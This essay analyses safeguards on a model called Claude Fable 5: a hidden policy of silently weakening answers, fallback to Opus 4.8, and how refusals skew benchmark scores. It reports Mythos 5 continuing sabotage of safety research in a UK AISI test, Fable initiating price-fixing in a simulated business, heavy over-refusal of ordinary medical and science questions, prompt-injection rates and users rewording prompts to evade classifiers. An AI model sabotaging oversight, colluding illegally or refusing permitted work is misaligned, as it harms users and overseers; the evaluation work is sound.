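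If the answer only gets somewhat worse, the attacker has to judge the quality of every reply. That is slower and less certain, particularly for hard engineering questions, which even a model at full strength answers unevenly. The company can then keep the classifier narrow, since attackers can't easily work out what triggers it. Mowshowitz calls the policy a serious mistake, but still thinks it was the most user-friendly way to meet Anthropic's requirements, judged only by the answers users received. It would have worsened answers for fewer people than a visible safeguard would have.

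This argument raises the question of why Anthropic didn't hide its other safeguards too. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that attacks and biological weapons seem more urgent than competition between AI developers. Fable could have pretended to search a program for security flaws and reported only the obvious ones. One likely reason not to do this is that a company checking its own software might take the poor result as evidence that the software was secure. With a visible fallback, the company would at least know that a weaker model had done the search. But an engineer who unknowingly builds a training system on weakened advice is in a similar position, so this is also a reason not to hide the AI development safeguard.

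It is also unclear how well secrecy would have worked against the intended targets. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, who can get around account bans and ignore its terms. In the comments on the *Thoughts* essay, one reader predicted that Chinese developers would learn the pattern within a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen Mythos do AI research at full strength has nothing to compare the weakened answers with. The hidden version lasted less than two days, too short to show who was right. The published policy had already given rivals reason to be suspicious, but they couldn't use it to identify which answers were weakened.

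### What users lose when they can't see the flag

Users can't report false alarms that they don't know about. The visible biology classifier shows how useful such reports can be. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade from Fable to Opus on the day after the launch, but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Because the downgrade was visible, an outsider could find the false alarm, publish it and confirm that it was gone. If Fable had instead given a slightly vague answer about protein, the article would have had nothing to report.

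The AI development safeguard produced a similar case once it was visible. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had asked Fable to check some possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and the safeguard switched them to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the change without the notice. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that even a switch to a less capable model can be hard to spot from the answer alone. It also suggests that some people would have lost little by the switch, which favors a visible fallback.

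When Anthropic reversed the policy, it directed users to a feedback command, a thumbs-down button on fallbacks and an appeal form. All three depend on the user knowing that a safeguard was triggered. The company would also have had less reason to fix a hidden classifier, because wrongly flagged customers would not have known to complain.

The safeguard posed a particular problem for safety researchers because much of their work, such as training models to be safer or studying how they function internally, uses the same techniques as building a frontier model. *Thoughts* describes conversations with many of the essayist's friends in the field about whether the safeguard would affect their research. Almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable at all. These conversations took place in the first 24 hours and were not a survey, but they show an effect that Anthropic's 0.03% figure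 could not include. A researcher who avoids Fable for fear of a hidden limit loses all use of the model, even if the classifier would never have flagged the work.

Mowshowitz makes the same point with hypothetical figures. Suppose a hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but makes people worry about 3% of them. In a million requests, it weakens 300 answers and gives users reason to doubt 30,000. If the visible version has to trigger ten times as often, it affects 3,000 requests, and in each case the user knows that Opus answered. Mowshowitz considers the visible version much less disruptive. The conclusion depends on how widely the worry spreads, which nobody has measured. With these figures, though, a visible version that triggered 50 times as often as the hidden one would still affect fewer requests than the hidden one puts in doubt.

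Anthropic could also widen a hidden safeguard without anyone outside the company noticing. With a visible classifier, users would see more fallbacks and could complain about the new subjects it covered, but with a hidden one they might notice only that Fable seemed worse, which can happen for many reasons. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026, developers complained that Claude Code's performance had declined after quiet changes to the tool. A hidden safeguard would add another possible cause for such complaints, and users couldn't rule it out.

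In Anthropic's defense, Mowshowitz observes that every AI company already suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. The comparison is fair up to a point, but training changes the model for everyone, so a tester and a customer who ask the same question face the same limits. Fable's safeguard acted only on requests that a classifier had selected. A tester could find the model excellent on one set of programming problems without knowing that a customer's slightly different problem would get a deliberately weaker answer.

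### The cost of making it visible

Anthropic warned that the reversal would make the safeguard easier to get around, and that keeping it robust would mean more false alarms while the company improved the classifiers. Its spokesperson gave Goldman a similar warning about false alarms. Some users were already joking about rewording their research to avoid the flags, and Mowshowitz notes that people with worse intentions can do the same.

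The number of further cases is unknown. Anthropic removed its 0.03% estimate from the card's description of the safeguard and did not replace it. It has since reported progress in other areas, including the large cut in biology fallbacks in August. In the executive summary of its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the new model's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but it does not mention the safeguard on AI development there.

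The public learned about the hidden version only because Anthropic described it in the system card, and the outcry began with people who read it there. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, the apps and the API would have looked the same. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced interventions of this kind. There is no evidence that it had used any before without announcing them, but users would have had little chance of finding out if it had. A company that kept the same practice secret would probably have avoided the two days of criticism Anthropic received, at least until an employee revealed the practice.

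## What benchmark scores measure when safeguards intervene

A tester who can see when a safeguard intervenes can count how often it does, but must then decide how to score the affected tasks. In one test of Claude Fable 5, that decision alone moved the model from second place to 94th.

### Scoring a flagged task

Suppose a tester runs a benchmark on Fable and the safety classifiers flag a share *f* of the tasks. Fable gets a share *a* of the unflagged tasks right. If a fallback model takes over the flagged tasks, it gets a share *b* of them right. The tester can then report any of these scores:

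| Scoring rule | Formula | Whose results it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Blended score | (1 − *f*)·*a* + *f*·*b* | A user whose product switches to the fallback |
| Refusals counted as failures | (1 − *f*)·*a* | A developer who gets a refusal and stops there |
| Unflagged tasks only | *a* | Anyone whose work never triggers the classifiers |

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) reports Fable's score under three ways of handling blocked questions. The benchmark shows a model what a small hidden program does to some strings of 0s and 1s, then asks what the program would do to a new string. When the model had seen eight examples, Fable's cybersecurity filter blocked 12 of the 120 questions, although the strings contained no code. Fable answered 107 of the other 108 correctly, so it scored 99% on those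 questions and 89% when blocked questions counted as failures. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions instead, the score was 92%.

None of these is the score of the underlying model. That would require its accuracy on the flagged tasks, *c*, which an ordinary customer can't observe:

underlying model's score = (1 − *f*)·*a* + *f*·*c*

Since *c* is between 0 and 1, the underlying model's score is between (1 − *f*)·*a* and (1 − *f*)·*a* + *f*, a range of width *f*. In the example, the range runs from 89% to 99%.

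A tester can narrow the range by making assumptions. If the underlying model does at least as well as the fallback on flagged tasks, its score is at least the blended score. If the flagged tasks are about as hard as the rest, the model's score is close to *a*.

The second assumption fails in Ozelim and Zenil's test. They replaced Fable's refusals with Opus 4.8's answers from a separate run, and the combined score was 91%, so Opus got only about two of the 12 flagged questions right, compared with 74% of all the questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got about seven of the 12 right and 95% of the others. The filter also flagged questions most often when the examples left the answer ambiguous. Fable's 99% is therefore probably higher than the underlying model would have scored on the full set.

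The range holds only if the safeguards don't affect unflagged tasks. With a silent limit like the one Fable had at launch, the tester would count a weakened answer as an ordinary wrong one, and the underlying model's true score could be above the top of the range.

The range also does not account for chance. When Ozelim and Zenil resent 898 of the prompts to Fable a few hours later, it gave the same answer only 86% of the time. They could not tell whether the differences came from randomness in the model's output or from an unannounced change on Anthropic's servers.

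### The missing points on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 provide a test of the blended formula. The benchmark has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Anthropic reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

If the flagged trials were typical, Fable's score should be a weighted average of the other two:

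0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so their entire 3.7-point difference should come from the 20.9% of tasks that were flagged. Mythos 5 would then need to beat the fallback by about 18 points on those tasks (3.7 divided by 0.209), but it led Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points on the full benchmark.

The flagged tasks have to be ones on which Opus is especially weak compared with Mythos, not just harder for both models. If both did 20 points worse on them, the gap between the models would stay the same, and the formula would still predict 86.9%. A wider gap is plausible for security work, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

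If this were the full explanation, Fable users would be missing about 70% of the new model's improvement on this benchmark. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, but Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6. The missing 3.7 points would come from the fifth of trials in which the safeguards fired.

Switching models partway through a task could also hurt performance. Opus may have to continue from half-finished files and a plan it would not have chosen, with less time left. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), an Accomplish AI study of how programming agents cope with corporate security restrictions, recorded which model served each request in its own run of the same benchmark. Of its 801 Fable trials, 27.6% included at least one answer from Opus 4.8. Opus handled 12.9% of trials from start to finish, so both models worked on the same task in 14.7% of trials.

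Sometimes the fallback doesn't help. In Davidovich and colleagues' trials of a protein-design task, Opus 4.8 was already handling every request when it refused to continue. Every Claude model they tested refused that task. Ozelim and Zenil found that 43 of 1,080 prompts produced no answer even with fallback on. The fallback had refused 38 of those 43, although Opus 4.8 running alone refused only one of the 1,080. Falling back to Opus therefore doesn't always give the same result as choosing Opus from the start.

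Chance is a third possible explanation for the missing points. Anthropic ran 445 trials each for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, five per task. If it ran the same number for Fable and the trials were independent, the standard error of the difference between the predicted and actual scores would be about 2.1 points. A gap of 2.6 points or more in either direction would then occur by chance more than one time in five. The real standard error is probably smaller, because all three models attempted the same 89 tasks and repeated attempts at a very easy or very hard task usually have the same result.

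Even so, differences of this size are common between runs. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, tested GPT-5.5 with the same testing software and effort setting as Anthropic, and got 81% where Anthropic got 83%. *Claude Fable 5*, a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, lists Fable at 80.52% on Terminal-Bench with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, nearly four points below Anthropic's figure. The published scores aren't enough to separate the effects of task type, switching and chance.

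The fallback rate also varies between testers. Davidovich and colleagues measured 27.6% and Anthropic measured 20.9% on the same tasks with the same effort setting. Davidovich and colleagues used Claude Code, while Anthropic used a simpler tool called mini-SWE-agent. The classifiers' input includes whatever the tool sends along with the task, so the choice of tool could affect how often they fire. Two-thirds of the 801 trials also had extra security restrictions. These seem a less likely cause, because Davidovich and colleagues found that outright refusals did not consistently increase as they tightened the restrictions. Refusals instead followed the content of the tasks, and all 98 trials with a refusal, across five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, involved just 16 of the 89 tasks.

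### Which configuration produced the headline scores

Most benchmarks in Anthropic's June summary have a score for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 but not both. Anthropic explains that Fable's scores include its production safeguards and the fallback to Opus 4.8. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Subject | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Programming | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
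| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Using a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| FrontierCode (Diamond) | Programming | none | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions | 59.0% | none | 49.8% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set | Biology | 46.1% | none | 40% |
| HealthBench Professional | Health | 66.0% | none | 56.9% |
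| ProgramBench | Rebuilding programs | 84–93% | none | 79–88% |

The first four rows show the only benchmarks in the summary with scores for both Fable and Mythos. Fable nearly matches Mythos on three of them, and the gap is largest on Terminal-Bench. All four involve programming or operating a computer. The summary has only Mythos scores for biology and health, where the launch classifiers were broadest.

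ProgramBench has no Fable score because the classifiers block the whole benchmark. Each task gives the model a finished program and its documentation, and the model has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic says this falls within a category of work that Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block. Since *f* is 1 in the formulas, Fable's blended score would be the score of Opus 4.8, its score with refusals counted as failures would be zero, and there would be no unflagged tasks to average. The underlying model's score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so only someone with access to Mythos 5 could check Anthropic's 84–93%.

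Ozelim and Zenil had the same problem with Claude Opus 5, which refused all 27 questions in a pilot run. They told the model that the questions came from a benchmark, but it still refused.

### How outside testers scored Fable

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, supported Anthropic by testing Fable before its launch. It published a blended score of 64.9 for Fable, which ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, a combination of ten benchmarks. About 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Anthropic reported a fallback rate of under 5%, but that was for sessions of ordinary use, which include far fewer graduate-level science questions than the index does.

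These fallbacks reduce Fable's measured lead over Opus 4.8. Opus supplies Fable's answer to each flagged question, so the two should do about equally well on those, and any real lead has to come from the other questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, with 9% of questions falling back. On the questions Fable answered itself, its lead must have been closer to 8 points.

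Most of the 6-point difference between this 53% and Anthropic's 59.0% for Mythos 5 probably comes from how Artificial Analysis and Anthropic ran the test, so it isn't a measure of the safeguards' effect. Opus 4.8 also scored about 4 points lower in Artificial Analysis's test than in Anthropic's, and the safeguards on Fable can't have caused that.

Vals AI scored Fable in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Fallback answers contributed nearly 38 percentage points of the higher score, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the questions. The lower score mostly reflects how much of the test involves biology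 and chemistry. Anthropic's 94.1% for Mythos 5 is consistent with both of Vals AI's figures, because the underlying model could have scored anywhere from 55.56% to at least 93%.

On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, the same rule change lowered Fable's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Refusals therefore hardly mattered for a typical business customer but made a very large difference to a scientist. Vals AI says refusals mainly affected Terminal-Bench and the academic benchmarks GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU.

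The organizers of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, split Fable's results by which model did the work. The RDI Foundation and a UC Berkeley research center jointly lead the benchmark, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. On those same tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Fable's safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

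These figures don't fit together as the blended formula says they should. The article puts the share of tasks that Fable refused at about 35%. With that share, the overall rate would be 21.0%:

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

Fable's overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted only about 15% of the tasks. The 35% may include refusals that did not lead to a switch, or the organizers may have weighted the tasks differently. The discrepancy matters because GPT-5.5's overall rate was 24.0%, only two points higher than Fable's, which is a difference of two or three tasks out of the 122 in version 1.1 of the benchmark.

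The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with its ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable. As a safety measure, Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, whether or not its safeguards flagged them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation did not want to expose its private test questions and said it would publish results if it could run the test without handing them over. Private questions are valuable because no developer can have trained on them.

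### Medical questions that Fable refused

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) compares Fable with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 on eight medical and biological benchmarks. The other models rarely refused. Fable refused some questions on five of the benchmarks, and it refused 1,115 of 1,122 on RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the most likely rare diseases.

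For the four text benchmarks, the study's figures give these ranges for the underlying model:

| Benchmark | Share refused | Refusals as failures | Answered questions only | Range for the underlying model | Best of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 79.7–97.1% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 65.0–85.0% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 57.7–70.1% | 54.6% |
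| RareBench, first diagnosis | 99.4% | 0.4% | 4 of 6 | 0.4–99.7% | 27.7% |

MedXpertQA Text is the only benchmark on which Fable's entire range is above the best score of the other models, so Fable would rank first there even if the underlying model had failed every question that Fable refused. On MedQA and PubMedQA, Fable could be first or last, and the RareBench result provides almost no information about its ability.

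Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable equals or beats the other models on every benchmark when it answers. On MedQA, however, they compare its accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all 1,273 questions. A fair comparison would use the same questions for every model, and the results on the 258 questions Fable failed or refused hint at what it would show. The other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. About 36 of the 258 were wrong answers, so every other model correctly answered at least about 179 of the roughly 222 questions Fable refused.

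Fable's safeguards had therefore removed mostly easy questions. Leaving them out tends to lower the other models' scores, which would favor Fable, but the published totals don't show by how much. Opus 4.8's accuracy on the questions Fable answered could be from about 94% to 98%, so it isn't clear whether Fable's 96.6% is better. Ozelim and Zenil made the fair comparison in their own test, where Fable got 99% on the questions it answered and GPT-5.6 got 91% on the same ones.

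Refusals in the medical study were only partly predictable. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic-science part of the US medical licensing exam. On RareBench, Fable refused nearly all the cases from a collection of inherited metabolic diseases, but only about half of those from another collection, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. In one group of cases, it answered two about Marfan syndrome and refused another. When the researchers used a plainer prompt, without the opening that cast the model as an assistant to a specialist physician, Fable answered 104 of the 1,115 cases it had refused, and its first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of them. The other models had scored between 20.9% and 27.7% on the full set, but the 104 cases were only those that got past the safeguards and may have been easier than average.

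Anthropic's launch materials said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, but Okonkwo and colleagues never saw this fallback. All 1,945 refusals in their study carried Fable's name. This puzzled the researchers, who took it as evidence that the safeguards were not working as Anthropic had described.

The API's default explains why the refusals appeared under Fable's name, since developers get a refusal unless they turn fallback on. The researchers used the API and don't mention turning fallback on. Some refusals also came with partial text, which fits a classifier stopping an answer partway through. To explain the refusals of ordinary exam questions, the researchers considered that either the biology classifier was blocking questions well outside its stated scope or Fable had a safeguard that Anthropic hadn't described. Anthropic later said it had launched Fable with almost all biology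 queries blocked, which supports the first explanation.

### Scores that go out of date

The company can retune a classifier at any time, which can change *f* and therefore every score except the underlying model's. For example, when Fable returned in July 2026 after the government restrictions, Anthropic had added a new cybersecurity classifier. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) had reported the model's June results on a programming benchmark run by Mercor, an AI data company. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports a second test after the relaunch. Mercor says the new classifier flagged more harmless programming and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8.

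| Part of APEX-SWE | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Observability (diagnosing faults from a system's records) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Integration (connecting software services) | 61.33% | 59.33% |

Fable's overall score fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. It kept first place, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 20 points to 9.5. Its results on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of work in law, banking and consulting, hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in debugging, which supports Mercor's explanation, because a general decline in the model would probably have affected both benchmarks.

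The size of the drop is still surprising. If Fable typically scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.8, the new classifier would have had to divert about half of all the tasks to lower Fable's score by 10 points. Either it diverted that many, or Opus was especially weak on the diverted tasks, or switching models partway through made the results worse.

The August update to the biology classifier should have had the opposite effect. If refusals on MedQA fell by 85%, as biology fallbacks did in Anthropic's tests, Fable's score with refusals counted as failures would rise from 79.7% to about 94% without any change to the model's weights. This assumes that Fable would do as well on the newly allowed questions as on the others. The real change could be quite different, because exam questions are not a sample of customers' requests. Opus 5 is also now the fallback for biology, so both *b* and *f* are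 out of date in a blended score from June.

On the puzzle benchmark described in *EnigmaForge* (2026), Anthropic's filter blocked Fable 5 in 206 of 600 attempts and the newer Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, in 585. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered, several of which were among the hardest. Wording also affected refusals. Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but accepted some of those written as prose. The researchers report scores affected by blocks and refusals as lower bounds, and warn that a benchmark that counts refusals as failures partly ranks models by "filter-survival".

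Some benchmarks penalize a refusal even more heavily. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) by default gives −1 to any run without a valid answer. Fable 5.1 refused 69 of 100 tasks and Opus 5.5 refused 56, and they took the bottom two places among 13 configurations. Opus 5.5 averaged −0.329 overall, but about 0.5 on the tasks it attempted if refusals were its only invalid runs. Both models refused every medicine task but only a few in materials science, so a ranking based only on materials science tasks could look very different.

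With Fable 5.1, a refusal can also come late in a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the biology benchmarks it covers, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. Before these late refusals, the model had typically run four commands, and in 40% of cases it had opened a data file in a format that biologists use for gene activity in single cells. This suggests that the classifier was responding to the data rather than the question. A more thorough model could trigger more refusals on the same task because it opens more files.

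Testers have responded by publishing more than one number. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a Terminal-Bench score of 85.02% for the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and 79.03% if every trial that used a fallback counts as a failure. It also reports that 23 of the 267 trials used a fallback. The two scores correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 fallback trials (70%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 211 of the other 244 (86%). The underlying model's score on this run must be between 79.0% and 87.6%, a much narrower range than for the medical benchmarks.

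*DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, instead replaces each Fable refusal with the result of Opus 5 working on the same task from the beginning. This avoids handing over half-finished work, so the result may not match what a customer gets when the switch happens partway through a task. Using eight other models' results to measure difficulty, the researchers found no significant difference in difficulty between the tasks Fable refused and those it answered. Refusals depended more on subject, with Fable refusing every task in 12 of the 32 task families and none in 16. The researchers warn that the difficulty finding doesn't make a score on the answered tasks comparable with other models' scores on the full benchmark, and that anyone reporting such a score should say how many tasks it covers.

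The filters still affected Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models that control robots will carry out hazardous instructions. In 42 of 340 simulated laboratory episodes, a filter cut off at least one of Fable 5.2's turns. The researchers count a blocked answer as a refusal, which is the safe result on a hazardous task. A block that would lower Fable's score on a capability benchmark can therefore improve its score on a safety benchmark.

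## When the version tested is not the version served

Safeguards can change a safety result as much as they change a benchmark score. Before the June 2026 launch, Anthropic tested how often prompt injections could hijack Claude Mythos 5 while it was using a web browser. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a web page or file that a model may follow as if the user had written them. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 6.5% with the safeguards Anthropic had already deployed, and to zero with an updated set it still planned to deploy.

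The weights were the same each time. The 0% figure was for a product that didn't exist yet. The 6.5% figure was closest to what users of Anthropic's own browser products faced that week. A developer building a browser tool without those safeguards would have needed the 29.7% figure.

A safety test measures the weights together with the instructions, filters and tools around them. The result applies to another configuration only if there is good reason to think the differences don't matter.

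### Which version supports which claim

Besides Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic tested helpful-only versions of the model, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Testers use such versions to find out what a model knows, because refusals would hide it. Some of these were snapshots, copies of the model saved partway through training. The main safety claims in the June system card rest on these versions:

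| Subject | Version tested | What Anthropic concludes about other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and chemical weapons: expert attacks, trials with volunteers, tests on known pathogens | An earlier helpful-only snapshot | The final Mythos 5 is probably about as capable |
| Designing new biological sequences | Final Mythos 5 | None needed for the underlying model |
| Hacking ability | Mythos 5 with safeguards off | Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 |
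| Prompt injection and malicious use of agents | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 inherits the results, with extra protection |
| Alignment, including deception and reckless actions | Mostly Mythos 5 | Fable 5 is similar |
| Misuse with safeguards on | Fable 5, falling back to Opus 4.8 | None needed for the apps |
| Answers to harmful and harmless requests | Both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None needed |
| Strength of the cybersecurity safeguards | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | The two sets of safeguards are similar |

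Keeping these versions apart is hard even for Anthropic. Two days after the launch, it corrected charts for three benchmarks (FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench) in which it had written "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

The weapons tests require the smallest inference from the version tested to the version served. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only snapshot with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. This is plausible, because training a model to refuse mostly affects which requests it complies with. The missing comparison matters more because Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be close to, though below, its threshold for helping to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Some of the evidence came from the earlier snapshot, so even a modest gain in later training could have mattered. Anthropic ran two automated biology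 tests on the final model because refusals didn't affect them. Running them on the snapshot too would have been a simple way to compare the two models.

Anthropic reported results on political influence campaigns for both helpful-only and fully trained models. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 met 67.1% of the success criteria in a simulated voter-suppression campaign, while the fully trained models refused essentially from the first turn. Readers can therefore see what the model could do and whether the finished version would do it.

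### From Mythos 5 to Fable 5

Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers fired consistently across its hacking tests, so Opus 4.8 would answer the requests and Fable would perform almost identically to Opus. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic also reported that Fable made no progress on the hacking evaluations when the classifiers blocked requests without passing them to Opus.

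This is good evidence about people who don't try to get around the classifiers. It is less complete than a score for the product would be, because the flag on ExploitBench came after 27 turns on average. Fable could use those turns to read code and plan, and Opus might then build on that work. The conclusion also doesn't apply to someone who defeats the classifiers, since that person would have the full abilities of the underlying model.

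In September, Anthropic used the same reasoning for Fable 5.1, although the safeguards had changed. The new classifiers let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders than to attackers. Fable 5.1 itself would normally answer such requests. Anthropic still concluded that Fable 5.1 gave no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers had fired throughout its capability tests. But those tests require working exploits, which the classifiers still block.

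The conclusion of "no advantage over Opus 4.8" holds for building exploits but probably not for finding flaws. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the June results. The practical risk may be small, because the publicly available Opus 5 scored 79.4% and may also search source code.

The claim about prompt injection has a different weakness, because Fable 5's fallback can move users to a less resistant model. Anthropic tested only Mythos 5 because classifiers that block or reroute requests would have mixed their effects with the model's own behavior. It then described Fable 5 as inheriting Mythos 5's resistance, with the classifiers and fallback as an additional layer of protection. In programming tasks with safeguards on, however, attacks succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against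 Opus 4.8 with reasoning enabled. A programmer whose session falls back to Opus moves to a model about five times as easy to hijack on this test. In the browser test, with the safeguards deployed at the time, the ranking was reversed, with attack success rates of 6.5% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

Fallback can therefore make a user safer or less safe from prompt injection, depending on the product. Text that the user didn't write can also trigger a fallback, as Kaplan found with a web page about biology. An attacker might be able to trigger one on purpose and then exploit the weaker model, and tests of Mythos 5 alone would not reveal this.

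### Alignment as a mixture

Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for example by being honest with users and avoiding destructive shortcuts. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model. That reasoning covers only the answers Fable writes itself. The system card has a better argument, because Anthropic describes Fable's overall behavior there as generally a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and it found those two models roughly comparable in its broad alignment tests.

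If both models misbehave about equally often, the mixture should too, whatever the fallback rate. The argument is weaker for behaviors on which the models differ. The UK AISI gave models a record in which an AI agent had begun to sabotage safety research, then let them continue from there. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, and Opus 4.8 1% of the time. Fable's rate would depend on which model was answering. The UK AISI acknowledges that the situation is artificial, because models may never face such a record in real use.

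On launch day, an altered version of Mythos 5 also served users, alongside the unmodified Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It answered requests about AI development when the silent limit acted on them. It handled very little traffic, but results for the other two models could not show how it behaved.

One outside test produced a result that applies to both the product and the underlying model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending machine business in competition with other models. Fable was the only one to initiate price-fixing, and it did so after calling the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation." Anthropic notes that no part of this evaluation triggered a fallback, which is a much stronger basis for applying the result to both than assuming that the safeguards never acted.

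Anthropic also tested Fable directly with its safeguards on. An AI investigator (a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8) tried to get Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 to help with misuse, in about 440 investigations of each. Fable appeared less susceptible than the other two overall. Requests to Fable fell back to Opus in more than half of the transcripts, compared with fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use.

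These safeguards-on investigations are the most direct evidence about misuse of the product, but they are narrower than the main alignment assessment, which involved about 2,900 investigations per model and covered subjects such as deception and reckless actions. The smaller study used only misuse scenarios and limited the investigator to 50 actions, so it gives little information about whether Fable might delete a user's files or lie about finishing a task. It also used automatic fallback, as the apps do, and the API's default refusals should make misuse harder still.

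For the September models, Anthropic again compared safeguards on a smaller set of about 720 conversation-only scenarios. The main assessment used about 2,100 scenarios, some of which gave the model real tools on an isolated computer.

### The same name with different instructions

Anthropic tested both versions on harmful requests in seven languages. Here the instructions around the model made more difference than the distinction between Mythos and Fable:

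| Version | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, API without a system prompt | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5, API without a system prompt | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, Claude app | 98.51% | 0.49% |

The gap between the first two rows is within the margin of error. Many of the requests probably fell outside the subjects that Fable's new classifiers cover. The app adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. This prompt roughly halved the share of harmful responses, from 3.06% to 1.49%, and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

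In longer conversations about child safety, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 88% of the time through the API and 96% of the time with the app's instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable instructions, but the app's result does not apply to services built on Fable 5 without them. Anthropic calls the Fable figures a snapshot from early June because it updates system prompts and classifiers more often than it releases models.

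### Whose safeguards the attackers tested

The external bug bounty that Anthropic cited at launch had a public and a private part. Anthropic says that participants in the public part attacked Opus 4.8 running safeguards similar to Fable's. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular, simpler task. Participants in the private part attacked Fable itself and found no jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions.

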